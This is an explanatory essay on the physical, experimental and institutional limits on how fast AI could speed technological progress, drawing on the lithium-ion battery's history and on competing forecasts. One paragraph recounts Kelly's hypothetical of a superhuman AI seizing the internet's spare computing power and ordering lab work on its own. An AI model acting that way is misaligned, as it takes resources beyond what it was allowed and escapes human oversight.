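# How Fast Can Breakthroughs Move from the Laboratory into Use? Physical and Experimental Limits on Technological Speed

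## From laboratory result to technology in use

Technological development turns a discovery into something people use. A new material or effect has to become a working model, then a product that a factory can make in quantity, and then something that buyers want and can afford. This process often takes decades. How much it could be shortened has become a practical question because of artificial intelligence. If AI systems come to reason much faster or much better than people, new medicines, materials and machines might arrive sooner, perhaps much sooner. That depends on how much of the time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for chemicals to react, cells to grow, factories to be built and customers to decide.

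### One product, stage by stage

A common scheme divides the path from laboratory to use into six stages: discovery, proof of concept (a demonstration that the effect works in a device), prototype, pilot plant (a small factory that tests the production method), mass production and wide adoption. Real projects return to earlier stages, as the lithium-ion battery did more than once.

In a battery, ions (charged atoms) travel between two electrodes through an electrolyte. According to *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2019), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Walter Rüdorff showed in 1965 that lithium can slip between the layers of a compound called titanium disulfide. Nobody can schedule a discovery like this, because it depends on someone making the right material and noticing what it does.

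In 1976, M. Stanley Whittingham, working with the oil company Exxon, demonstrated a rechargeable cell with one electrode of titanium disulfide and the other of lithium metal. Exxon built larger versions, but with repeated charging, needles of lithium grew from the metal until they touched the opposite electrode and short-circuited the cell, and commercial development mostly stopped. Work returned to the laboratory, and in 1979–80 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better positive electrode, lithium cobalt oxide.

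Akira Yoshino, a chemist at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, began working on the negative electrode in 1981. He wanted to replace the dangerous lithium metal with polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity. In *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery*, Yoshino (2019) recalled being held up for months because every positive electrode he knew of lacked lithium, which his plastic could not supply. On the last working day of 1982, he was clearing his office, had a free afternoon, and read Goodenough's 1980 paper. A test-tube cell that combined polyacetylene with Goodenough's electrode material worked at the start of 1983.

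A prototype has to meet all its requirements at once. Yoshino's cell was a third lighter than the nickel-cadmium batteries of the day but hardly smaller, and electronics firms wanted small batteries. Yoshino told Sawai in *The invention of rechargeable batteries* (2020) that the Asahi Kasei team learned this from a battery executive they happened to know. Carbon is denser than the plastic in the cell, so the team tried samples from many manufacturers in 1984. None worked. The team then learned that a fibre research centre inside Asahi Kasei had grown a carbon fibre that did, and Yoshino filed the patent on the carbon version in 1985. The next year his team dropped steel weights on cells at the company's explosives testing site. A lithium-metal cell was burning fiercely 20 seconds after the blow, while the new cell showed no sign of danger after an hour.

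It still took six years to get from the patent to the first sale, in 1991. The timeline in Yoshino's *Course of development of the lithium-ion battery (LIB), and recent technological trends* (2011) divides those years into a period of finding and solving problems and a period of developing the manufacturing process. This is the work of the pilot plant, which exposes faults that laboratory tests can miss. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) reports that in a typical coin-sized test cell with a lithium-metal electrode, the negative side can hold more than ten times as much charge as the positive side, while in the cell of a Volkswagen ID.3 electric car the ratio is 1.04. The spare lithium in the test cell can hide losses that would soon ruin a commercial battery.

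Mass production cannot begin until companies have raised money, lined up suppliers and built plants. Frith and colleagues roughly estimate that a battery project costs $10,000 to $100,000 at the earliest laboratory stage, that scaling up cell production to what carmakers need costs $1 billion to $10 billion, and that a plant can take several years to start producing after the investment. Carmakers also want proof that a supplier can manufacture in bulk before they approve its cells, so the supplier has to spend much of the money before it has approval.

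Adoption depends on changes in price, policy and other products. Early mobile phones ran on 5.5 volts and could use either lithium-ion or older batteries. When digital phones lowered the voltage to 3, they needed only one lithium-ion cell, compared with three of the older type, and phones soon switched completely to lithium-ion. Prices took longer to fall. Frith and colleagues estimate that cells cost about $5,000 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $101 in 2021, and find that the cost fell by 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, a fiftyfold fall requires between 13 and 14 doublings, or a roughly 12,000-fold increase in the total number of cells made. Materials also improved over those years, so the curve does not prove that higher production caused the fall, but it suggests that part of the learning happened in factories and could not have come before them.

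Cars came last. Carmakers began buying batteries in earnest around 2010, and by Yoshino's account sales took off after 2015, when Chinese regulation pushed manufacturers towards electric models. Adoption was still under way in 2025, sixty years after Rüdorff's result. According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), one in four new cars sold that year was electric, but only about one in twenty cars on the road, because owners keep the old ones for years.

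The time a technology takes to reach the market depends heavily on which prototype is counted as the first. The IEA's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario* gives 10 to 30 years from first prototype to market for lithium-ion batteries, solar panels and LEDs. The lithium-ion battery took 15 years if the count starts with Whittingham's cell of 1976, but only eight if it starts with Yoshino's of 1983.

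### Latency, throughput and serial depth

Latency and throughput are two kinds of speed that are easy to confuse. Latency is the time one step takes from start to finish, however many copies of it run in parallel. Throughput is the number of experiments or units completed per unit of time. More money can increase throughput fairly easily, but latency often depends on the thing being tested.

For example, Yoshino estimates that batteries for shared self-driving cars would have to survive 5,000 charging cycles. If one cycle takes four hours, the test lasts 20,000 hours, or about two years and three months. A thousand test benches can test a thousand battery recipes at once, but the results still take just as long. Engineers can shorten the test by charging the cells harder or by using early cycles to predict how the cells will perform in later ones, but then they have to check whether the shortcut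 is reliable.

Serial depth is the number of experiments that must follow one another because each depends on the last result. A thousand laboratories can run a thousand tests at once. They cannot run test 2 before test 1 has reported, if the outcome of test 1 decides what test 2 should be. Suppose a project needs N experiments, each with latency L, that the longest chain of dependent experiments has length d, and that there is room to run K experiments at a time. The duration T then has two lower limits:

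T ≥ N × L / K  and  T ≥ d × L

Suppose a project requires 1,000 experiments of one week each, with a serial depth of 20, meaning that the longest chain of experiments that must run one after another has 20 steps. A single laboratory running one experiment at a time needs 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. Fifty laboratories can finish in 20 weeks if the work divides evenly. A thousand laboratories also need 20 weeks, because they can't shorten the chain.

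The battery's history has this kind of depth. According to *A retrospective on lithium-ion batteries*, the failure of the lithium and titanium disulfide cell led Goodenough to look at layered oxides, and Yoshino's cell needed Goodenough's oxide. But not every delay was physically unavoidable. Goodenough's paper had been in print for about two years when Yoshino read it, and the carbon fibre came from Yoshino's own employer. Graphite, now the standard negative electrode, fell apart in early tests. The solution was ethylene carbonate, a solvent that most researchers had disregarded because of its high melting point. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that with graphite, the energy stored per litre soon doubled from its 1991 level. Better-informed or cleverer chemists might have saved years at these points, but they probably would still have needed the safety tests and the work on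 the production line.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out a limit on what extra processors can do for a computation. The rule that bears his name applies to any process in which one part gets faster and the rest does not:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole. However large s is, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p), because speeding up one part can never save more time than that part took.

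Yoshino's road from first experiments to first sale ran from 1981 to 1991. Imagine a ten-year project like it in which three years went on thinking and seven on physical work (the split is invented, for the sake of the sum). Now let the thinking go 1,000 times faster. Three years shrink to about a day, and the project still takes seven years: S = 1 / (0.7 + 0.0003), or a gain of 1.4 times. The result depends heavily on p:

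| Share of a ten-year project that is thinking | Time left when thinking runs 1,000 times faster | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.0 years | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.0 years | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 9.9 times |
| 99% | about 40 days | 91 times |

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses the same algebra to model AI-assisted work, with human judgement as the part that stays slow. In Liang's account, physical steps add further delay, so even if an AI could design the perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would take years.

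The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the mix of steps is fixed, and that assumption is disputed. A better thinker may choose more informative experiments and so need fewer. If the seven years of physical work in the example became two, the project would take two years instead of ten, a fivefold gain that the formula with p = 0.3 rules out. The computer scientist John Gustafson raised a different objection in 1988. He argued that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems, so speedup should not be measured on a fixed task. Similarly, abundant thought could launch a thousand technology projects where there used to be one. Each would still take seven years, but if they all started together and there were enough laboratories, there would be few results for seven years and then many at once.

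The number of laboratories matters because laboratories and researchers are complementary inputs, meaning that more of one adds little without more of the other. A thousand extra chemists would add little to a building with one furnace. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and simulations cut them to forty. The programme picks six to make, and only two fit the instrument schedule. DeBardeleben largely accepts that capable agents would also get better at choosing and checking, but no amount of inference can supply a measurement that nobody has made. Pure mathematics does not have this gap, since a computer can both propose a proof and check it, so p comes close to 1.

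### Scenarios built on faster thought

Forecasts of very fast progress vary. The simplest is that there will be minds that think as people do but far faster. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. A one-week experiment would feel to it like a 19-year wait, so it would have a strong reason to look for a way to do without the experiment.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. In one version, the software intelligence explosion, all the improvement comes from better algorithms running on a fixed stock of chips. In either case, AI's thinking gets better as well as faster, and Amdahl's law accounts only for the increase in speed.

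In the third scenario, a company, state or AI system suddenly gets so far ahead in a physical technology, such as weapons, medicine or manufacturing, that others cannot soon catch up. This would involve a discontinuity, a jump in some measure of technology equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. An intelligence explosion might lead to this, but not necessarily, and the steps in between are the same ones the battery had to go through.

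Two well-known forecasts imply a tenfold speedup from AI. As Liang summarises them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects hundreds of millions of AI agents to do a decade of research in a year, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects a century of biological progress in a decade. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup on a fixed mix of steps is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the original time went on steps AI can speed up. Anyone who accepts the tenfold figure for a laboratory science has to believe either that AI can speed up that much of the work or that it will change the mix of steps.

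### Where the positions part

There are three broad positions. Some think faster minds would mostly wait, because experiments, factories and institutions involve delays that thought cannot shorten. Others accept that physical steps remain but think abundant intelligence would run more of them in parallel, choose them better and cut the idle time between them, so that decades of progress could fit into a few years. The most radical view is that a far greater intelligence would need few experiments, because it could work out most of what it wanted from existing data.

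They disagree on these points:

- whether the decades that past technologies took reflect physical necessity, or mostly cost, habit and lack of urgency;
- whether the fastest discoveries and crash programmes on record show what is possible in general, or depended on conditions that seldom recur;
- how many experiments reasoning and simulation can replace;
- whether automated laboratories, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, shorten the wait for a result or only multiply the results;
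- how much of a clinical trial's length comes from the human body, and how much from recruitment and administration;
- how fast factories, power supply and robots can multiply once robots do much of the building;
- how far AI research, mathematics and software can go on their own, with no laboratory in the loop.

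## The case that the outside world sets the pace

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, that faster minds would mostly have to wait for the outside world. He was responding to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power, learns to design artificial proteins within hours, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, it receives the parts of a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly accepted that such an AI might exist by 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the day after it appeared.

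Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody yet knows how a cell ages, so even a perfect reader of the scientific literature could not find the answer there. Someone has to run the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells work at their own speed. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check it against the real one in real time. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

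He did not doubt that a super AI would speed up science. His argument rules out a revolution within a day or a year but leaves open one within twenty years. He shows that each experiment takes time to produce a result. The total wait also depends on how many experiments must be done one after another, and he only guesses that defeating death would take many generations of them.

### Why each discovery may cost more than the last

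In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet estimated that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he thought physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He argued that the first people to enter a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy, so everyone after them has to work harder for smaller results.

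He illustrated this with a small simulation. A field holds 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and each requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100 points. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and take whichever remaining discoveries give them the most impact for their points. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

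Chollet concluded that the impact of successive discoveries falls exponentially, and applied this to an AI that rewrites itself. If each discovery is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together can never be worth more than twice the first. The AI's speed depends on what it has learned so far, so its speed levels off while each new discovery is worth less, and progress slows towards zero.

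His own numbers suggest something milder. An exponential decline loses the same percentage at each step, but impact here drops by 61% and then by 21%. In a pool like Chollet's, total impact I grows roughly with the square root of total effort E, until researchers have spent about a third of the effort the whole pool requires. If the AI's effort per day is proportional to what it already knows, then

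I = a√E  and  dE/dt = bI  together give  I = (a²b/2) × t

where a and b are constants and t is time. Progress is then steady, without an explosion or a stall. The result depends on how steeply discoveries get harder, and Chollet said plainly that he chose random numbers because he had no data. He also allowed that growth could be exponential for a while if many big discoveries remain, and that new fields refill the pool, though he expected those to yield less over time too.

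This argument is also hard to use against fast AI progress because it concerns the amount of effort, and abundant AI would add a huge amount of effort. In Chollet's own model, progress is at least steady when resources grow exponentially. The argument applies better where progress requires more and more of something other than thought, such as bigger colliders or more patients. Chollet came closer to this in a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he granted that self-improvement is real but said that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

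### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University extended the argument from science to society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it affects many people, and each stage has its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk.

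| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Costly errors, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning new habits and avoiding new risks |
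| Diffusion | Use spreads and society adapts to it | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, norms and laws |

The stages form a loop, because developers find out what is wrong with a product by watching people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that improved through such loops. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades to improve, as better software let them drive in harder conditions and the data from those drives was used to improve the software again. Losing a game of chess harms no one, but a crash can kill someone, so developers could make each round of driving only somewhat larger than the last.

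Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar loops in most work that matters. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads, so an AI product may have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each firm. New knowledge about people, such as how drugs or economic policies affect them, requires experiments on people, and they think societies will not and should not let AI developers scale up those experiments quickly.

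People may also have access to a technology but use it little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after OpenAI released its slower, more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day. These figures come from the first years of a product that has since spread a good deal. They show that use can lag well behind release, but not how long the lag lasts.

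The case extends even to AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their conclusion would hold if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because what happens after invention sets the pace. The guide's reason is that many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself.

They have been less firm about this elsewhere. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But the need for this exception suggests that their argument depends at least partly on the speed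 of invention.

### Which limits would bind a more capable agent

Kelly's cells, the self-driving cars and the slow-moving office all show the outside world slowing technology, but for different reasons. An experiment may take time to run, the necessary data may not exist, or people may have to agree. A far more capable agent would still face the full delay from experiments, but only part of the delay from missing data or the need for agreement.

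No agent can avoid the time that physical processes take, but surprisingly little of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from this. A car journey takes minutes, so the length of journeys does not explain why self-driving cars needed two decades.

**Missing data** is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that self-driving cars took so long because their software learned inefficiently, and that there is no reason to think future AI will have the same weakness.

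This is a good answer about learning, but a developer also has to prove that the car is safe. If a regulator wants to be 95% sure that a car makes a serious error on fewer than one trip in a million, the cars have to complete about three million trips in a row without one, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 is about 0.05. A hundred cars making ten trips a day each would need more than eight years, and ten thousand cars would need a month. A more intelligent driver does not reduce the number of trips required, though a poor one fails and has to start again. The time needed depends on the number of cars, which in turn depends on money and on how much risk the public will accept from an unproven system.

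Better reasoning could replace other kinds of feedback from use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was drawing on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a fault that is hard to catch before deployment, but a sharp enough reviewer could have found it by reading the list of inputs. An AI agent could also learn much of a firm's unwritten knowledge the way a new employee does, by asking questions and watching colleagues, if the firm gave it access.

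Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who thinks fast progress is more likely, raised another possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan. An AI trained on games, code and simulated worlds, where data is easy to get, might be able to apply its skills to messy real-world tasks. Narayanan agreed that such a result would be strong evidence against his thesis. But as Kelly argued, the AI still could not know a fact about the world that nobody has measured.

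Human institutions cause most of the delay in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. *Lizka's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, lists reasons why automation might be slow: the AI cannot do the task, people do not trust it, customers prefer a human, firms take time to adopt it, or someone deliberately protects human jobs. A more capable AI removes the first obstacle and should gradually reduce distrust. It does nothing about customers who want a human or a profession that wants to keep its work, and it may make the profession resist harder.

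### Can AI do the work of adoption?

Adoption takes time partly because it takes work, and AI might do some of that work. The AI Futures Project's members note that a hospital buying older prediction software needed committee meetings, a contract, technicians and training sessions, but a doctor can consult a chatbot as she would a colleague, by typing in a treatment plan and asking whether anything looks wrong. The members cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. Steve Newman argues in *Lab vs. Life* that firms had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies, whereas AI might adapt to existing jobs.

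Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the evidence on doctors differently. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but "use" included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 76% and 12% is too wide to be due to chance and probably reflects differences in the surveys' respondents and questions. Neither number measures how often the AI's answer changed what the doctor did.

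Their more general reply is that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that were not holding it back. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the delay does obvious harm. The obstacle there is getting many parties to agree and pay, and a better plan does not necessarily help. But planning does slow some transitions. Factories took decades to profit from electricity because their owners had to work out a new layout before they could build it. AI might have drawn the layout in an afternoon, but people would still have had to put up the buildings and retrain the workers.

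The AI Futures Project's members go further and expect AI companies, which already use their own newest models, to reach superintelligence and then use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think the bottlenecks are in the outside world. Neither side has much evidence of how a bureaucracy would respond to an adviser far more capable than any it has dealt with.

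### Actors who do not wait for permission

A rule delays only those who follow it. Members of the AI Futures Project accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of studying the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Newman mentions countries with little regulation and companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. If such companies and countries gain a large enough advantage, cautious competitors have to copy them or lose.

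Narayanan and Kapoor respond by citing self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The two believe carelessness helped cause these failures. But these are only a few companies, in an industry where crashes are visible and it is obvious who is at fault. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in social media, where harms are hard to trace to a product, neither the market nor regulators did much to restrain the companies.

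They also recommend some of the restraint they describe. The guide states that many limits on AI's power are external "and should be". Newman summarizes the position as a prediction that AI will not break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice not to abandon caution. A limit that people choose can be a good one, but it lasts only as long as they keep choosing it, and a rival's success makes that harder.

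Cotra objected that AI takes a long time to reach the last and most conservative workplace, whereas a catastrophe needs only one place to start, and that regulation does not hold back harmful uses as it does helpful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case for slow change covers the economy. For misuse, they argue separately that defenders can use AI as well as attackers can and that governments should invest in defences throughout society. The 2025 essay also excludes military AI, although the AI Futures Project's members consider armed forces one of the three most important groups, along with AI companies and governments.

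An attacker or an army that ignores the rules can skip the licence, the ethics committee and the safety trial, but it still has to obtain materials, then build and test a new weapon that works. Narayanan and Kapoor would defend against biological weapons mainly by controlling who can buy the materials and equipment.

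## The case that decades of progress could fit into a few years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of what Kelly says, including that cells grow at their own pace and that theory cannot replace missing measurements. He still expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he places this forecast between two views he rejects: that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and that missing data and social obstacles would leave it with very little to add.

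He starts counting when "powerful AI" exists. By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer.

### The value of one more thinker

In economics, the marginal return on something is the gain from adding one more unit of it while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that limit how much or how quickly it helps.

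| Limit | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another | Learning from cells in a dish what used to take live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
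| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, far more computing power extends a forecast only slightly | Tools that act precisely on one part of a complex system, such as gene editing |
| Constraints from humans | Trial rules, habits and governments slow down technologies that work | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

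Kelly also used the example of particle physics. Amodei agrees with him but adds that superintelligent physicists might get a bigger collider built faster. He expects most of the limits to slow progress a lot at first, then less as AI finds ways around them. Those workarounds also take time to develop, so a new accelerator or a substitute for animal tests would speed up progress within the decade only if it were finished early enough for researchers to use it.

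### Why biology might be short of talent

Amodei, a former biologist, believes that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks they could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and gives three reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. And the successful projects were often small and neglected, so a lack of money was not what limited them. He adds that most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could work at the same time.

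The argument from small projects is the most persuasive, because a discovery made with ordinary equipment was not delayed by the need to build a giant machine. But Amodei considers only successes and does not ask how many equally talented people pursued neglected ideas that failed. Repeated success may also come from having a well-equipped laboratory and funders who prefer past winners.

His example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that comes from a bacterial immune system. He writes that biologists had known of this immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. In fact, they noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 but did not show by experiment that the repeats were part of an immune system until 2007. A better thinker might have guessed their function sooner, but would still have had to test the guess.

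Even if discoveries come ten times as fast, biology as a whole may not speed up that much. Suppose discoveries account for half of progress and the other half, the follow-up work, continues at its old pace. Biology then moves 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), and a decade brings 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching 100 years would require the follow-up work to speed up as well. Amodei writes that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the big discoveries, and his forecast depends most on this assumption. For the lithium-ion battery, the follow-up work between Yoshino's patent and the first sale took six years.

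Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten. Both would be hundredfold speedups, but ten years leave room for more rounds of experiments. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty notes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week. At a week per round, a series of experiments that each depend on the last can have about 50 rounds in a year and 500 in a decade, though any number of such series can run at the same time.

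McCarty thinks the main bottlenecks in biology are physical. Human cells divide about once a day, and nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene moved into a bacterium will make a working protein. Some of these limits can change. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists usually use to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes at best, but a salt-marsh species divides every 9.4 minutes. The price of made-to-order DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. McCarty and Amodei disagree mostly about the order of events. McCarty wants better laboratory methods first, because AI models of the cell need the data, while Amodei expects AI to invent the methods.

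Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* (2026) is more pessimistic about data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a huge, clean collection of shapes that biologists had already measured. Cancer researchers have no such collection and cannot easily make one, because measuring a cell's contents kills it, so nobody can watch the same tumour cell change. Transformer also points out that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market. This counts for little against Amodei's forecast, which covers the years after powerful AI arrives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he still put that arrival a year or two away. He also warned there that new drugs take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that AI would overload it unless governments reform it. He has suggested that trials could shrink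 to about a year, which the scientist Ruxandra Teslo disputes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They first estimate how quickly the amount of research done by AI could grow. Developers were using about 4.5 times more computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together, these gains came to more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers could use this gain to run ten times as many copies of a model on the same chips. The stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5 times a year, so the number of AI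 researchers could grow 25 times a year, compared with about 4% a year for human researchers.

They think AI will probably match the combined research effort of humanity within two decades, and they consider two scenarios for the decade after that. In the conservative one, training runs stop growing and other improvements slow down, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, it keeps growing 25-fold a year.

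The next step is to turn effort into technology. They use a standard economic model:

yearly growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects duplicated work among researchers active at the same time, so doubling their number speeds up progress by only 68%. The exponent 2.4 reflects Chollet's point that discoveries get harder and comes from estimates for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015.

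In the model, technology grows by 1.25% a year when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires growth ten times as fast. To reach that speed at once, research effort has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that speed as discoveries get harder, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort rises smoothly instead, it has to double every year, a thousandfold increase over the decade. In the conservative scenario, effort increases ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

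These numbers leave a lot of room for error in the growth rates. The trends may be less independent than they look. Companies buy chips partly because models keep improving, so a stall in one trend could slow the other. But even with half as many doublings as in the conservative scenario, effort would grow about 3,000-fold.

So far the model treats research as pure thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment by raising the requirement from a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. In a footnote, they support this with a second formula, in which C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment, both set to 1 at the start:

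S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

They choose 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development in the United States. If P does not grow at all, thinking has to jump 80-fold at first and then grow 57% a year. The total increase is about 7,400-fold, still less than 10,000.

### A formula without a ceiling

The result depends much more on the shape of this formula than on the exponent of 0.7. Under the formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories, so ten million times more thinking counts as 80,000 times more research even with no new equipment.

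Economists also use formulas in which one input is a poorer substitute for another. A simple one with the same starting shares is

S = 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3/P)

Under this formula, if physical work and equipment (P) stay at 1, research effort (S) can never exceed 3.3, even with unlimited thinking. Progress becomes 2.5 times faster at first, then slows as discoveries get harder. To raise research effort 600-fold, physical work and equipment would have to grow at least 180-fold in the decade, or 68% a year. Spending shares cannot show which formula is right, because they describe research in which thinking and equipment are both scarce, and the forecast concerns research with millions of times more thinking.

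MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a less favourable assumption, that each tenfold increase in research effort adds the same fixed amount to the speed of progress because more and more researchers have to wait for experiments done in sequence. Ten million times more effort would then make progress about 13 times faster by the end of the decade, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The average over the ten years is about seven times, which gives 70 years of progress, and this calculation doesn't account for discoveries getting harder.

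They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their reasons is that progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce that much progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. Unlike the century Amodei describes, though, this one would bring no new cancer treatments. It may also be worth less than it sounds, because a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and now produces less than 1% of national output.

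Their other main reason is that if experiments are the bottleneck, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best ones and analysing the results. People would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, and later robots to run them. In the second formula, each unit of P would then do more, and there would be more units. How much more is an empirical question that the model does not settle.

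### Where a 90% share comes from

Liang explains Amodei's tenfold figure with Amdahl's law. Suppose that 90% of scientific work is routine, such as running standard tests and analysing data, and the other 10% is a chain of insights, each of which depends on the one before. If AI reduces the routine work to almost nothing, science can go at most ten times faster, which would fit a century of biology into ten years.

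The match with Amodei's forecast is weak evidence, because Liang's 90% figure is hypothetical, not measured. If insight made up 5% of the work, the limit would be a 20-fold speedup, and at 20% it would be fivefold. Reaching the limit would also require routine work to take no time. Liang considers a tenfold speedup of the routine part plausible, but that would make the work as a whole only 5.3 times faster, since 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) = 5.3. A century of progress would then take 19 years.

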